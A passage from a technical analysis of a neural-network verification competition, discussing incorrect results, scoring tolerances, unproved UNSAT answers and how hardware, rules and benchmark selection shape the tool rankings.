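The leading tools now perform similarly on ACAS Xu, which took Reluplex days. The malware classifiers need almost no search. NeuralSAT falls behind α,β-CROWN mainly on the larger image classifiers, although both tools use the same bounding library and ran on the same type of machine.

### Wrong answers and lucky ones

The organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's results in 2026 as "incorrect" or lacking a counterexample. This category includes both dangerous errors, where a verifier returns UNSAT although a counterexample exists, and real violations that the verifier found but reported badly. Agate, a new tool, had 955 such results, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out.

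NeuralSAT had 86 of its 94 faults on a benchmark of text classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 queries there, which shows that at least 58 of the 86 faults were on queries with a real counterexample. It does not show whether NeuralSAT answered UNSAT or returned a counterexample that failed the check. The organisers tightened this check in 2026 to require that the input meet the specification exactly. The stricter check may have caused the faults, since another verifier, nnenum, went from one fault on this benchmark in 2024 to 54 in 2026.

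The remaining eight faults are more worrying. They occurred on SoundnessBench, which tests verifiers on networks with hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT correctly proved the 14 requirements that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also proved, so all eight faults were on the other 46 queries. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of those and had one fault.

Small rounding differences can also change the count. In 2025 the organisers scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing counterexamples to miss the specification by up to a millionth. The second method turned 12 of NeuralSAT's accepted UNSAT answers into errors, raising its total errors from 5 to 17.

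A tool can also earn points for UNSAT answers it has not proved, because the organisers treat such an answer as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and it answers UNSAT if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 the organisers accepted 1,122 of SobolBox's UNSAT answers under the exact rule, the third-highest number of any tool and more than PyRAT's. Under the rule with a tolerance they accepted 740, and its faults rose from 55 to 437.

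A checkable proof would distinguish a real UNSAT result from a good guess. In both 2025 and 2026, the organisers named requiring proofs for UNSAT results as a long-term goal. This requirement would help the hybrids, which already have proof formats, but NeuralSAT's checker does not yet support many of the competition's networks.

### Vibecheck and what the rankings measure

Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 2,278.6 points, 3% behind α,β-CROWN, and gave no incorrect results. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, used the coding tool Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and tuned ReLU slopes with a GPU branch-and-bound search that its developers think may be new.

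This makes the ranking harder to read as a comparison of designs. α,β-CROWN's 2026 team had nine members and years of earlier work to build on, while NeuralSAT's and Vibecheck's teams had two members each. If two people can nearly match the leading tool in two months, a gap between two verifiers may reflect how much effort went into the code. Vibecheck's success shows that published numerical methods are enough for a very fast verifier, without a SAT solver or learned clauses from SMT, but it is weak evidence of how fast a hybrid could be after a similar effort.

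The rules also favour throughput. The time limit was 20 seconds per query for the text classifiers and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu in 2024, whereas parallel PICID averaged 128 seconds on ACAS Xu's UNSAT queries in its developers' tests. Machines of equal price can also have different hardware. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used a GPU machine, including all of the top eight.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks, since teams propose them and vote on which ones count. α,β-CROWN's team proposed CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and removed the queries that plain CROWN could verify. This makes the benchmarks harder, but it also selects for problems where better bounds and a fast search help. However, the benchmark of robustly trained image classifiers deliberately includes queries that α,β-CROWN could not solve in 1,000 seconds. Tuning for each benchmark also helps α,β-CROWN.

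Comparing NeuralSAT with α,β-CROWN is still the most informative, because both use the same bounding library and the same type of machine. NeuralSAT has not finished ahead of α,β-CROWN in any year, despite its clause learning. One possible reason, suggested by the modest gains from BICCOS, is that learned clauses add little to a verifier that already has strong bounds. Marabou's results are harder to interpret because it differs from α,β-CROWN in bounds, search and hardware.
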